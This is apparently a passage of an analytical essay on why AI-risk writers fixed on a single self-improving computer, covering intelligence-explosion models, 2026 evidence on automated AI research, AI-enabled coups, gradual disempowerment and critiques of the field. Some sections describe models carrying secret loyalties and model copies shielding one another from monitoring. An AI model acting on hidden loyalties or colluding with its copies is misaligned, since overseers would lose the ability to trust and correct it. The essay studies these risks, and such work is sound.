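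The lone computer may have remained for several reasons. Machine minds may have a higher ceiling than human ones, and software may be unusually good at improving software. If the change is fast, whoever reaches superhuman intelligence first may win. An organisation set up to build AI may have shaped how later writers saw the problem, and one agent is easier to reason about than many. Each explanation implies something slightly different about who would write what, so the written record can help us choose between them.

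### How far could a machine mind go?

Bostrom ranked AI above the other paths largely because he thought machines could eventually become the most intelligent. Besides being faster than brains and easier to copy and edit, they can be much bigger. Nerve signals travel at no more than about 120 metres a second. If the most distant parts of a mind must exchange a message and a reply within a hundredth of a second, a mind made of nerves can be at most 60 centimetres across. One that sent its signals at the speed of light could be 1,500 kilometres across.

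In a draft of his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that a village idiot and Einstein would both fit into a small dot on the scale from an amoeba to a human, though people tend to think of intelligence as whatever separates Einstein from the idiot. If so, there is no obvious reason for the scale to stop just above Einstein. He also argued that AI would probably come before scanned brains running as software. Running one would take far more computing power than the brain itself has, along with very detailed pictures of its circuits, and he thought anyone with both could probably have built an AI already.

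If the high ceiling explains the attention to machines, it should also explain the same writers' interest in brain emulation, because an emulated mind is just as easy to copy and speed up. Bostrom wrote about emulation at length, Hanson modelled an economy of emulated workers, and the Singularity Institute recommended research on it in 2010. Implants, which leave the brain much as it was, got far less attention.

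The explanation fits Vinge less well. He accepted that machines had more room to grow than people did, but he still expected humans plus the Internet to come first. A route with a lower limit could still pass human intelligence sooner. The explanation also gives no reason to expect only one machine, because if copying is such an advantage, there should be a great many.

### What happens when a program improves itself?

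A program that is good at programming can work on itself, which is the heart of I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Bostrom expressed it as a simple relation:

rate of improvement = effort ÷ difficulty

Effort is the amount of skilled work that goes into improving the system, and difficulty is how much of that work each further unit of intelligence takes. Bostrom called them optimisation power and recalcitrance.

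Suppose a system has an ability of 100 units. People put 100 units of effort into improving it every year, and each unit of improvement takes 10 units of effort. The system then grows linearly, gaining 10 units a year to reach 200 after ten years and 300 after twenty.

Now suppose the system takes over the research, so that the effort equals its ability. Progress starts at the same pace, since 100 ÷ 10 is still 10, but every gain in ability adds to the effort. Ability now grows exponentially, at a continuous rate of 10% a year, and reaches 272 after ten years and 739 after twenty.

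The exponential result depends on the difficulty staying at 10 however clever the system becomes. The table shows some alternatives. In every row, ability starts at 100 and initially grows by 10 units a year.

| Effort | Difficulty | Ability after 10 years | Ability after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant human effort | Constant | 200 | 300 |
| Equal to the system's ability | Constant | 272 | 739 |
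| Equal to the system's ability | Doubles when ability doubles | 200 | 300 |
| Equal to the system's ability | Quadruples when ability doubles | 173 | 224 |
| Equal to the system's ability | Halves when ability doubles | Infinite | – |

A system that improves itself can therefore slow down, grow steadily or run away, depending on how the difficulty changes. If difficulty doubles whenever ability does, the system does no better than a fixed team of people. The calculation also leaves out the chips, electricity and time for experiments that a real project needs. A program doesn't automatically get more of these by becoming cleverer.

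The last row is roughly what Yudkowsky had in mind in 1998. Computers had been doubling in speed about every two years. If each doubling took the same amount of human effort, then each extra unit of speed was getting easier to obtain. He imagined computers taking over the research. They would need two years for the first doubling, one year for the next because they would now be running twice as fast, then six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point the speed would be infinite.

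In the 1998 debate on the Extropians list, Hanson replied that the effort had not been constant. Doubling times had not shortened in proportion to the number of hardware researchers, and he didn't think that doubling the number of researchers the next year would halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the story to illustrate positive feedback, not as a technical argument. Damien Sullivan added that this feedback was already happening, because engineers used each generation of chips to design the next. He saw why this would produce exponential growth but not why it would produce an explosion.

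Later evidence supports Hanson on this point. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research effort. Progress seems to get harder in most fields. An AI might still overcome this, but only if its own contribution grows quickly enough.

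Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, introduced the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A nuclear reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, and dies away if it leads to fewer than one. The average in Fermi's reactor was 1.0006, and the reactor's output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If they had all come out at once, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

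Yudkowsky thought self-improving machines would be well above the threshold. He argued that people had gained enormously from agriculture, science and computers but could not use those gains to make their brains larger or faster, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve its own mind. He also noted that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This suggests each step in intelligence was not vastly harder than the last, though it is only weak evidence about engineers, who don't work the way natural selection does.

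He also described the opposite case, in which equal gains in performance take exponentially more computing. Millions of copies of John von Neumann would then achieve only a little more than a single copy, and they might not be worth building.

*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* makes the more specific objection that an AI that stayed on the same chips might run out of software improvements quite soon. Programmers long ago got everything they could out of the old Atari consoles, for example, and no one, however clever, will get a modern game engine to run on one. The objection is good against a program rewriting itself in isolation, but weaker against one that can rent, buy or steal more computers, as Yudkowsky imagined. It is also hard to know how close today's AI software is to its limit.

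The Institute's 2010 paper and Yudkowsky's 2013 report both begin with Good's argument, which fits the idea that belief in self-improvement kept the machine route alive. But people found the argument convincing well before anyone had worked out the details. Yudkowsky still presented it as an open problem in 2013, and he quoted Anders Sandberg's complaint that there was "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur".

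### Would the first machine win?

A fast takeoff would help explain why people imagined one machine. Suppose two projects follow the same path three months apart. If ability doubles once a year, the leader will be only 19% ahead. If it doubles every month, the leader will be eight times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times. Bostrom thought two projects were unlikely to go through a very fast takeoff at the same time, but that several could go through a slow one together.

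One reason to expect a fast takeoff was that good software might arrive late. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) describes a "computing overhang", in which computers keep getting cheaper while researchers struggle to find the right program. Once they find it, they can immediately run it on enormous amounts of hardware. Yudkowsky and colleagues had also thought there might be a glut of hardware that would let many copies run at high speed. So far this has not happened. AI software has improved along with the hardware, and AI companies are short of chips.

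Hanson's main reply was that one project would not make most of the improvements. In 1998 he told the Extropians that progress in AI seemed to depend on "lots of little insights", whereas Yudkowsky expected a few big ones. A big insight might belong to one team, but thousands of small ones will usually be spread across many teams, which can copy, sell and combine them.

Yudkowsky later summarised Hanson's view as he understood it, noting that Hanson had not confirmed the summary. Any one AI would be insignificant beside an economy of seven billion people, so for some time most progress in AI would come from the world economy rather than from an AI improving itself. The result would still be dramatic, since Hanson predicted that the economy would take between a month and a year to double. But people would have some chance to react, and no single machine would control everything.

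The arithmetic for the two projects also applies here. If rivals can copy every advance within three months and ability doubles once a year, the leader can never be more than 19% ahead. At the fastest rate in Hanson's range, one doubling a month, the leader could be eight times as capable as its rivals. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how quickly rivals can copy an advance compared with how quickly the leader makes the next few. An AI company can keep a method secret for a while, but researchers change jobs, publish papers and work out what competitors must have done.

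Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on the blog Overcoming Bias from June to December 2008. In June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, they debated whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, reported that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. He gave the result little weight because he thought contrarians usually win such debates. The clearest change was that the combined vote for the two sides fell by twenty.

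If beliefs about speed explain why people pictured a lone computer, those who expect a fast change should write about one agent, and those who expect a slower change should write about many. This fits Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom well, but not Vinge, who in 1998 thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff through huge numbers of small processors. A fast takeoff favours whoever is first, but that could be a network, or people working with one. The argument about speed leads to a lone computer only if there is a separate reason to think a computer will be first.

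### Institutions, habit and convenience

Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build an AI. Ten years later, according to Yudkowsky and colleagues, its "primary approach" to reducing risk was to promote AI whose benevolent motives would survive self-improvement. The Institute was too small to do all the research itself, so it hoped to start research elsewhere through its visiting fellows, conferences and papers. People who came to the subject this way would naturally have seen it as a problem about machines.

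They also had little else to read. In his 2006 draft, Yudkowsky wrote that he knew of no major works on catastrophic risks from AI that he could cite. He thanked Bostrom, Hanson and John Clark, among others, for comments, and all three had taken part in the 1998 debate about Vinge's Singularity. The circle was so small that its members' assumptions could easily have spread to everyone else.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* recounts how its author first read about the Singularity in 2005, in a book by Ray Kurzweil, and assumed Kurzweil was crazy. In 2006 he discovered Bostrom and Yudkowsky and began to follow the Institute. His account is direct evidence that the Institute drew in at least one later writer. He and others might have paid more attention to amplification if they had started elsewhere, but that is only conjecture.

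The habit of thinking about machines is older than the Institute. Good published his argument in 1965, and Vinge remarked on the habit in 1993. In *The Era of Global Risk*, John Burden, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone call their history of the field "From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline", which dates the field's beginnings to about half a century before the Institute existed.

Yudkowsky also chose AI before there was an institution to defend. He later explained in his chapter that he had considered both AI and human enhancement at the start of his career, and chose AI mainly because he didn't expect enhancement to produce anyone smarter than existing humans in time to matter. He was not very confident about this, but he thought neglecting AI was the greater risk. If enhancement turned out to be easier, his work on friendly AI would do no harm, but if AI was easier and nobody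 had worked on making it friendly, the mistake could be fatal.

That is a good argument for some people to work on friendly AI, but a weaker argument for nearly everyone to work on it, because the first few people to prepare for a neglected route will probably achieve more than the next few to work on a popular route.

Institutional loyalty does not seem to be the whole explanation, because the Institute did not ignore its critics or the alternatives to AI. It published Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), and by 2024 its leaders hoped that enhanced humans would work out how to make AI safe. They were willing to change their minds about the remedy, but they still saw the machine as the danger. Loyalty therefore explains the focus on machines better for the people who came later than for the founders, who had chosen machines for their own reasons.

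One agent with one goal is also easier to analyse. To show that an AI might keep its motives while improving itself, Yudkowsky and colleagues used the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he doesn't want to kill people now. The argument requires an agent with settled goals that decides whether to change them, and the Internet's users do not form such an agent. Research on single agents did roughly come before research on groups, since the main reports on the risks from groups of AI agents appeared only in 2025. Convenience would explain that order, but so would a belief that single agents were more dangerous. Yudkowsky also deliberately wrote of "agencies" in 2013 to include well-coordinated groups, so he evidently did not think his argument about growth required a single mind.

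### Where does the machine route stand in late 2026?

Vinge expected superhuman intelligence by 2030. No machine had reached that level by October 2026, at least in the general sense he meant, but machines were much closer to it than when he died in 2024.

One measure of progress is the length of the longest tasks that a model can complete in about half of its attempts, based on how long they would take a skilled person. *Automating AI Research* (2026), from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, lists about 30 seconds for the best model of 2022, 4 minutes for 2023, 40 minutes for 2024, 6 hours for 2025 and 12 hours for early 2026. This is more than a thousandfold increase, or one doubling every four to five months.

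If the figure kept doubling every five months, it would pass 35,000 hours by the end of 2030, which is about eighteen years of full-time work. That would probably satisfy Vinge, but the calculation is not very reliable, because the tasks are mostly in software, where answers are unusually easy to check, and few trends this steep continue for long.

AI systems also do a growing share of the work of building AI. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's claim that its model Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the company released a preview of its coding tool. Cunningham and colleagues add that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since a worse programmer may need more of them. A better sign is how often a model makes better decisions than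 human researchers about what to do next in AI research. A Claude model did so 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the models of 2025.

Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that, within a year or two, each leading company's "workforce" will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI agents. These automated researchers may be copies of the same few models, but they are not a lone computer, because they work on many tasks at once and rival companies have their own.

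Whether this work is starting a runaway is a separate question. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether progress in AI would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding people and chips. They multiply three numbers:

1. how much algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort;
2. how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable;
3. how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

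If the product is greater than one, each round of improvement makes the next round faster. If it is exactly one, growth is exponential, and if it is below one, growth gradually slows.

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. From past data, they estimate that the ratio of growth in algorithms to growth in effort is about 1, and that the effect of better algorithms on capability is about 6.5. For the product to exceed one, each extra point on the index must add more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, to research productivity.

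The best recent models score about 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When that model came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product roughly 0.6, so on these figures the feedback is real but not yet self-sustaining.

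Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate because the staff were judging their own productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive, which would be only 2 to 4% per point.

But the 15% threshold may also be too high. It is based on algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, and one cited estimate is tenfold. That would lower the threshold to about 7%, so a gain of 9% a point would be enough. The highest estimates for both numbers imply that a runaway has already begun, while more cautious ones imply that it is still some way off. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

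Progress can be very fast without any runaway. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and companies have also been hiring quickly. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rising difficulty of research and derives a number similar to an epidemic's reproduction number. In that model, progress can be rapid while the number is below one, and the number can also rise above one before anyone notices an acceleration. The pace of progress in 2026 is therefore not enough to show whether a runaway has begun.

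A runaway might also start and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost only halves. Research may also need more computing power for experiments than companies can build. In the United States, local opposition stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

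Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are more open to the possibility of explosive growth. In a simple simulation, they assume that AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Gains in one kind of research then help the others, and higher output funds more research, until growth becomes infinite within six years. This result depends on software research being fully automated from the start, which it is not yet.

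Vinge's prediction requires only a machine more intelligent than people, not infinite growth or even self-sustaining acceleration. Companies might build such a machine by 2030 just by continuing to add chips and researchers. None of the other three routes has made comparable progress, so there is now good reason to give the machine route most of the attention.

These reasons cannot explain why Yudkowsky and others chose the machine route, because they did so before 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests and the current run of progress started. They also did not foresee how that route would succeed. Backpropagation trains a neural network by adjusting its connections to reduce its errors. In 2006 Yudkowsky compared early researchers' hopes for networks trained this way to alchemy, but engineers now train the leading models by the same method. In 2010 he and his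 colleagues at the Institute suspected that AI was mainly a software problem, which would need new insight and would not "fall to Moore's Law". Much of the progress since then has come from using far more hardware.

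## What did the narrowing leave out, and does it count against the lone-computer picture?

Even if writers on AI risk were right to concentrate on machines, they may have overlooked dangers that Vinge linked to the other routes. He worried about a small enhanced elite, nationalistic group minds, a world of embedded devices as unstable as financial markets, and the loss of a fixed self when minds can merge. Researchers have since studied dangers similar to each of these, usually with AI systems in place of amplified people. Some critics go further and distrust the field's whole account of the danger because of the field's history.

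### A small group with a great deal of power

The elite in Vinge's essay would have been more intelligent than everyone else. In their April 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could let even a handful of people of ordinary intelligence seize a country, because they would no longer need much help. A coup has always required soldiers who obey and officials who keep working, and any of them may refuse. If AI systems could fight and administer, those refusals would no longer protect the country.

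A leader could staff an army or a ministry with AI systems personally loyal to that leader. Developers could build a secret loyalty into a model, and every copy would carry that loyalty into whatever organisation used it. Or a few people at one company could have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, check models for hidden loyalties, and make sure no small group has the best systems to itself. Vinge wanted public research on amplification for a similar reason.

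Better control of machines doesn't prevent this and may make it easier. A researcher who fears that a superhuman computer will pursue its own goals wants to make it obedient, but someone planning a coup would also want an obedient machine. This elite would still be easier to deal with than Vinge's in one respect, because its power depends on access to computers. A court or a rival could in principle cut off that access, whereas nobody can take back a person's improved brain.

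### Institutions that no longer need people

When Vinge considered how bad the world after the Singularity could be, he repeated, in a parenthesis, a remark Eric Drexler had made about nanotechnology. Drexler had suggested that governments might simply decide they no longer needed citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops much the same idea into a long argument.

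Kulveit and colleagues ask why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. Their answer is partly that people steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but they put more weight on the fact that the systems can't run without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, so companies need people as both customers and workers. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs guards.

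If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that need disappears, along with most of people's leverage. This can happen without anyone planning it, because companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't, and countries that keep people in charge fall behind their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that rely on oil revenue, whose rulers can listen less to their citizens because they hardly depend on taxing them.

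The obvious remedies may only move the problem. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, for example, people can buy food, but they depend on the government for their money. Since the government no longer needs their taxes, it has lost one of its main reasons to look after them.

In the milder version of this future, people are rich but decide very little. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and they struggle to get necessities. The milder version resembles the best outcome Vinge could imagine for people who chose to stay as they were. He hoped they would be treated kindly, perhaps with "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". Vinge considered that appearance a kindness, but Kulveit and colleagues consider elections that no longer affect what happens part of the harm.

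Each AI could do exactly what its owner asked while all this happened, so making a single powerful machine safe would not be enough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists gradual loss of control alongside the older kind of catastrophe, and similarly classes it as an unintended danger that comes from many agents rather than one.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the people in this story hardly fight back. He points out that the scenario includes much feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down. People also act on what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, whatever the state of its accounts. He uses "social singularity" for the upheaval that people might cause because they expect superhuman machines, possibly before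 any exist.

Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would organise to stop the process, and argued that companies would weaken the resistance by using their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. That is possible, but Jedlička is right that their account makes the decline look smoother than it probably would be. Local opposition had already stopped some American data centres by early 2026. His correction offers little comfort, because he expects serious social conflict. Timing also matters, because strikes achieve very little once employers no longer need the workers.

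### Crowds, markets and air conditioners

Kulveit and colleagues' worry about ideologies resembles Vinge's fear of nationalist group minds. An idea can spread well even if it harms the people who believe it. So far that harm has had a limit, because an ideology that destroys its believers runs out of people to pass it on. AI systems could pass it on instead. In the extreme case, most people would become a resource for cultural battles they barely understood.

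Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data for later models, and some other companies' models now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The example shows a pattern of behaviour spreading partly through machines, but it is very different from a nationalist movement. Vinge's version also needed no AI, only a large country full of angry people with telephones.

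While Vinge feared that embedded devices would behave like financial markets, Kulveit and colleagues worry about the markets themselves, which might become too fast for people to take part in. A small example occurred on 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour as automated trading programs reacted to one another. Lewis Hammond and his co-authors included such destabilising dynamics in their 2025 report on groups of AI agents.

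After the 2010 crash, the exchanges cancelled thousands of trades. A similar failure in physical devices would be worse, because actions such as a door opening or a car braking can't be cancelled afterward. Some of the closest research comes from computer security. In 2018 Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and Vincent Poor simulated an attacker who had taken over a large number of air conditioners and heaters, and found that switching them on together could cause blackouts. Engineers had been studying part of what Vinge feared under another name, so someone who read only the literature on superhuman AI might wrongly conclude that everyone had forgotten it.

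### Where does one mind end?

Vinge thought the main problem with the Singularity was that it contradicts some of people's deepest beliefs about what they are, not that humans would lose their central place. He wrote that ordinary ideas of good and evil assume isolated, unchanging minds connected only by slow links. If people could copy and merge pieces of themselves, it would be hard to say who should keep a promise made by someone who had since merged with three others.

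This question also interested people who weren't worried about AI. The philosopher Derek Parfit had written at length about divided and duplicated people in 1984. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a political version of the problem, in which a digital mind that has a vote and can copy itself can outvote everyone else. Susan Schneider warned in *Artificial You* (2019) that a person who replaced enough of their brain with chips might not survive, even if something that remembered being them did.

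The problem also affects the lone-computer picture, which assumes that one can count the computers. Jan Kulveit discussed this in a 2025 essay, *The Pando Problem*, named after an aspen grove in Utah whose tens of thousands of trunks share one root system. It is unclear whether the individual in an AI system is the trained model, one running copy of it, or the character it plays. A company might ask one copy of a model to report another's misbehavior, but this is a poor safeguard if both copies act as though they were the same individual.

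### What do critics infer from the field's origins?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to belong to the longtermist movement, coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The list includes the Extropians who debated Vinge in 1998 and singularitarianism, which took its name from the Singularity.

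In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres traced the effort to build artificial general intelligence back through transhumanism to the eugenics movement. Torres explained the connection at an event transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* Early eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children, and some later asked why they should stop at the best possible human. Later transhumanists shared that ambition but hoped to achieve it with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI.

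*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded, concludes that racism, sexism and other attitudes that drove the eugenicists remain widespread among people building general AI. According to the page, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, and the builders use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. Gebru and Torres urged researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can properly test, instead of trying to build a machine that does everything.

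At the Truthdig event, Gebru also recalled someone telling her, more than ten years earlier, that preventing even a tiny chance of extinction by AI mattered more than anything else, because so many people might live in the future. She thought this was ridiculous, but back then she could avoid the people who believed it. She said they had since moved to the forefront of AI funding.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) applies this criticism to the rules that decide when and why AI companies must act on a risk. They require a company to act only if a listed danger appears. Harms to Black and other marginalised people are not listed, so they don't require a company to act, however common they become.

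Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the label picks out something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely decide the future. But Brennan argues that plenty of people worry about AI without being transhumanists, and that the real disagreement is "about factual matters". Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction within thirty years will worry about it whatever they think of eugenics. *Against TESCREALISM* adds that Torres commits the genetic fallacy by judging a belief by its origins, which is like calling someone a eugenicist because their great-great-grandfather was one.

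The defenders are right when the question is whether a superhuman machine would be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Andreessen share most of their intellectual ancestry but disagree completely about the danger, so nobody can use that ancestry to tell which of them is correct. Torres similarly says that the two camps want the same future and differ mainly over how likely AI is to kill everyone.

The charge of a genetic fallacy is too quick, however, when someone believes in the danger because many clever people do. Suppose ten writers warn about a superhuman machine, but seven of them got the idea from the other three. Their agreement is then closer to three independent opinions than ten. The early writers on AI risk did belong to a small circle, so an outsider should be less impressed by their agreement. This doesn't show that they were wrong, but it does mean the outsider has to look at their arguments.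 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had spent decades working on neural networks outside that circle, also began to warn publicly of extinction in 2023, though by then they could have read the earlier warnings.

Gebru and Torres's claims about present harms don't depend on the history either. If AI systems treat some groups badly and concentrate power in a few companies, those harms would be just as bad if the companies' founders had never heard of transhumanism. The advice to build systems for defined tasks can also be judged without the history.

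### What would the missing routes change?

Even if people divided their attention badly among Vinge's four routes, it doesn't follow that a lone superhuman computer is not dangerous. Suppose each route has an independent 20% chance of leading to disaster. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. A writer who considers only the computer will put the total at 20%, which is far too low, but will still have the right figure for the computer. Anyone who discovers the omission should therefore raise their estimate of the total risk without lowering their estimate for the computer.

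The first three routes are not independent, because Vinge thought they all relied on the same improvements in hardware. Suppose there is a 50% chance that hardware improves enough. If it does, each of the three has a 40% chance of leading to disaster, and if it doesn't, none of them can. Each still has a 20% chance overall. The chance that at least one of the three leads to disaster is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6³), or 39%. Including biology as an independent 20% risk raises the chance of at least one disaster to 51%. The table compares this with two more extreme assumptions.

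| How the routes are related | Disaster from the machine | Disaster from at least one route |
|---|---|---|
| All four are independent | 20% | 59% |
| The first three need the same hardware | 20% | 51% |
| The first three succeed or fail together | 20% | 36% |
| Only one of the four can ever happen | 20% | 80% |

The last row might apply if the first superhuman intelligence blocked all the others. The total varies a good deal between rows, so the 59% is not a reliable estimate. The machine's figure stays the same only because the example fixes it, and in practice new evidence could change it.

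For instance, suppose people learn that hardware has improved enough. The machine's chance then rises from 20% to 40%, but so do the chances for networks and interfaces, and the chance that at least one of the four routes succeeds rises to 83%. On Vinge's assumptions, the hardware progress that made people take AI more seriously was an equally good reason to take networks and interfaces seriously. Lowering their chances again would require separate evidence, such as the discovery that the human soon becomes the weaker half of a partnership with a machine.

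One route could also make another safer. Suppose there is a 30% chance that amplified people or a well-organised group mind will arrive in time to help control the machine, and that their help would cut the danger from 20% to 10%. The danger is then 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 10%, or 17%, and a writer who ignored amplification would have overstated it by three percentage points. But if people lose their influence over companies and governments first, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, they will be less able to control anything, and the danger will be higher than 20%. Either correction requires an estimate of how likely the help or the loss of influence is, and we can't get that estimate from the fact that earlier writers neglected the subject.

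The history is much better evidence that people divided their attention badly. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most work on existential risk from AI had been about deliberate misuse and abrupt action by misaligned systems. Their report and the one on coups both appeared that year, more than three decades after Vinge's essay. If the neglected dangers together were even a quarter as serious as the danger from a lone computer, they probably deserved more attention than they got.

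How much attention a danger deserves also depends on what another researcher could do about it. Brennan, defending effective altruists who spread their money over many causes, compares doing good to picking apples, which goes faster if you take the low ones from many trees than if you strip the tree that has the most. The same reasoning applies within AI risk. The first few people to ask how a general might use AI in a coup could start with basic questions, such as who is allowed to give the machines orders, while the hundredth person to ask how to contain a superintelligence probably had only harder questions left.
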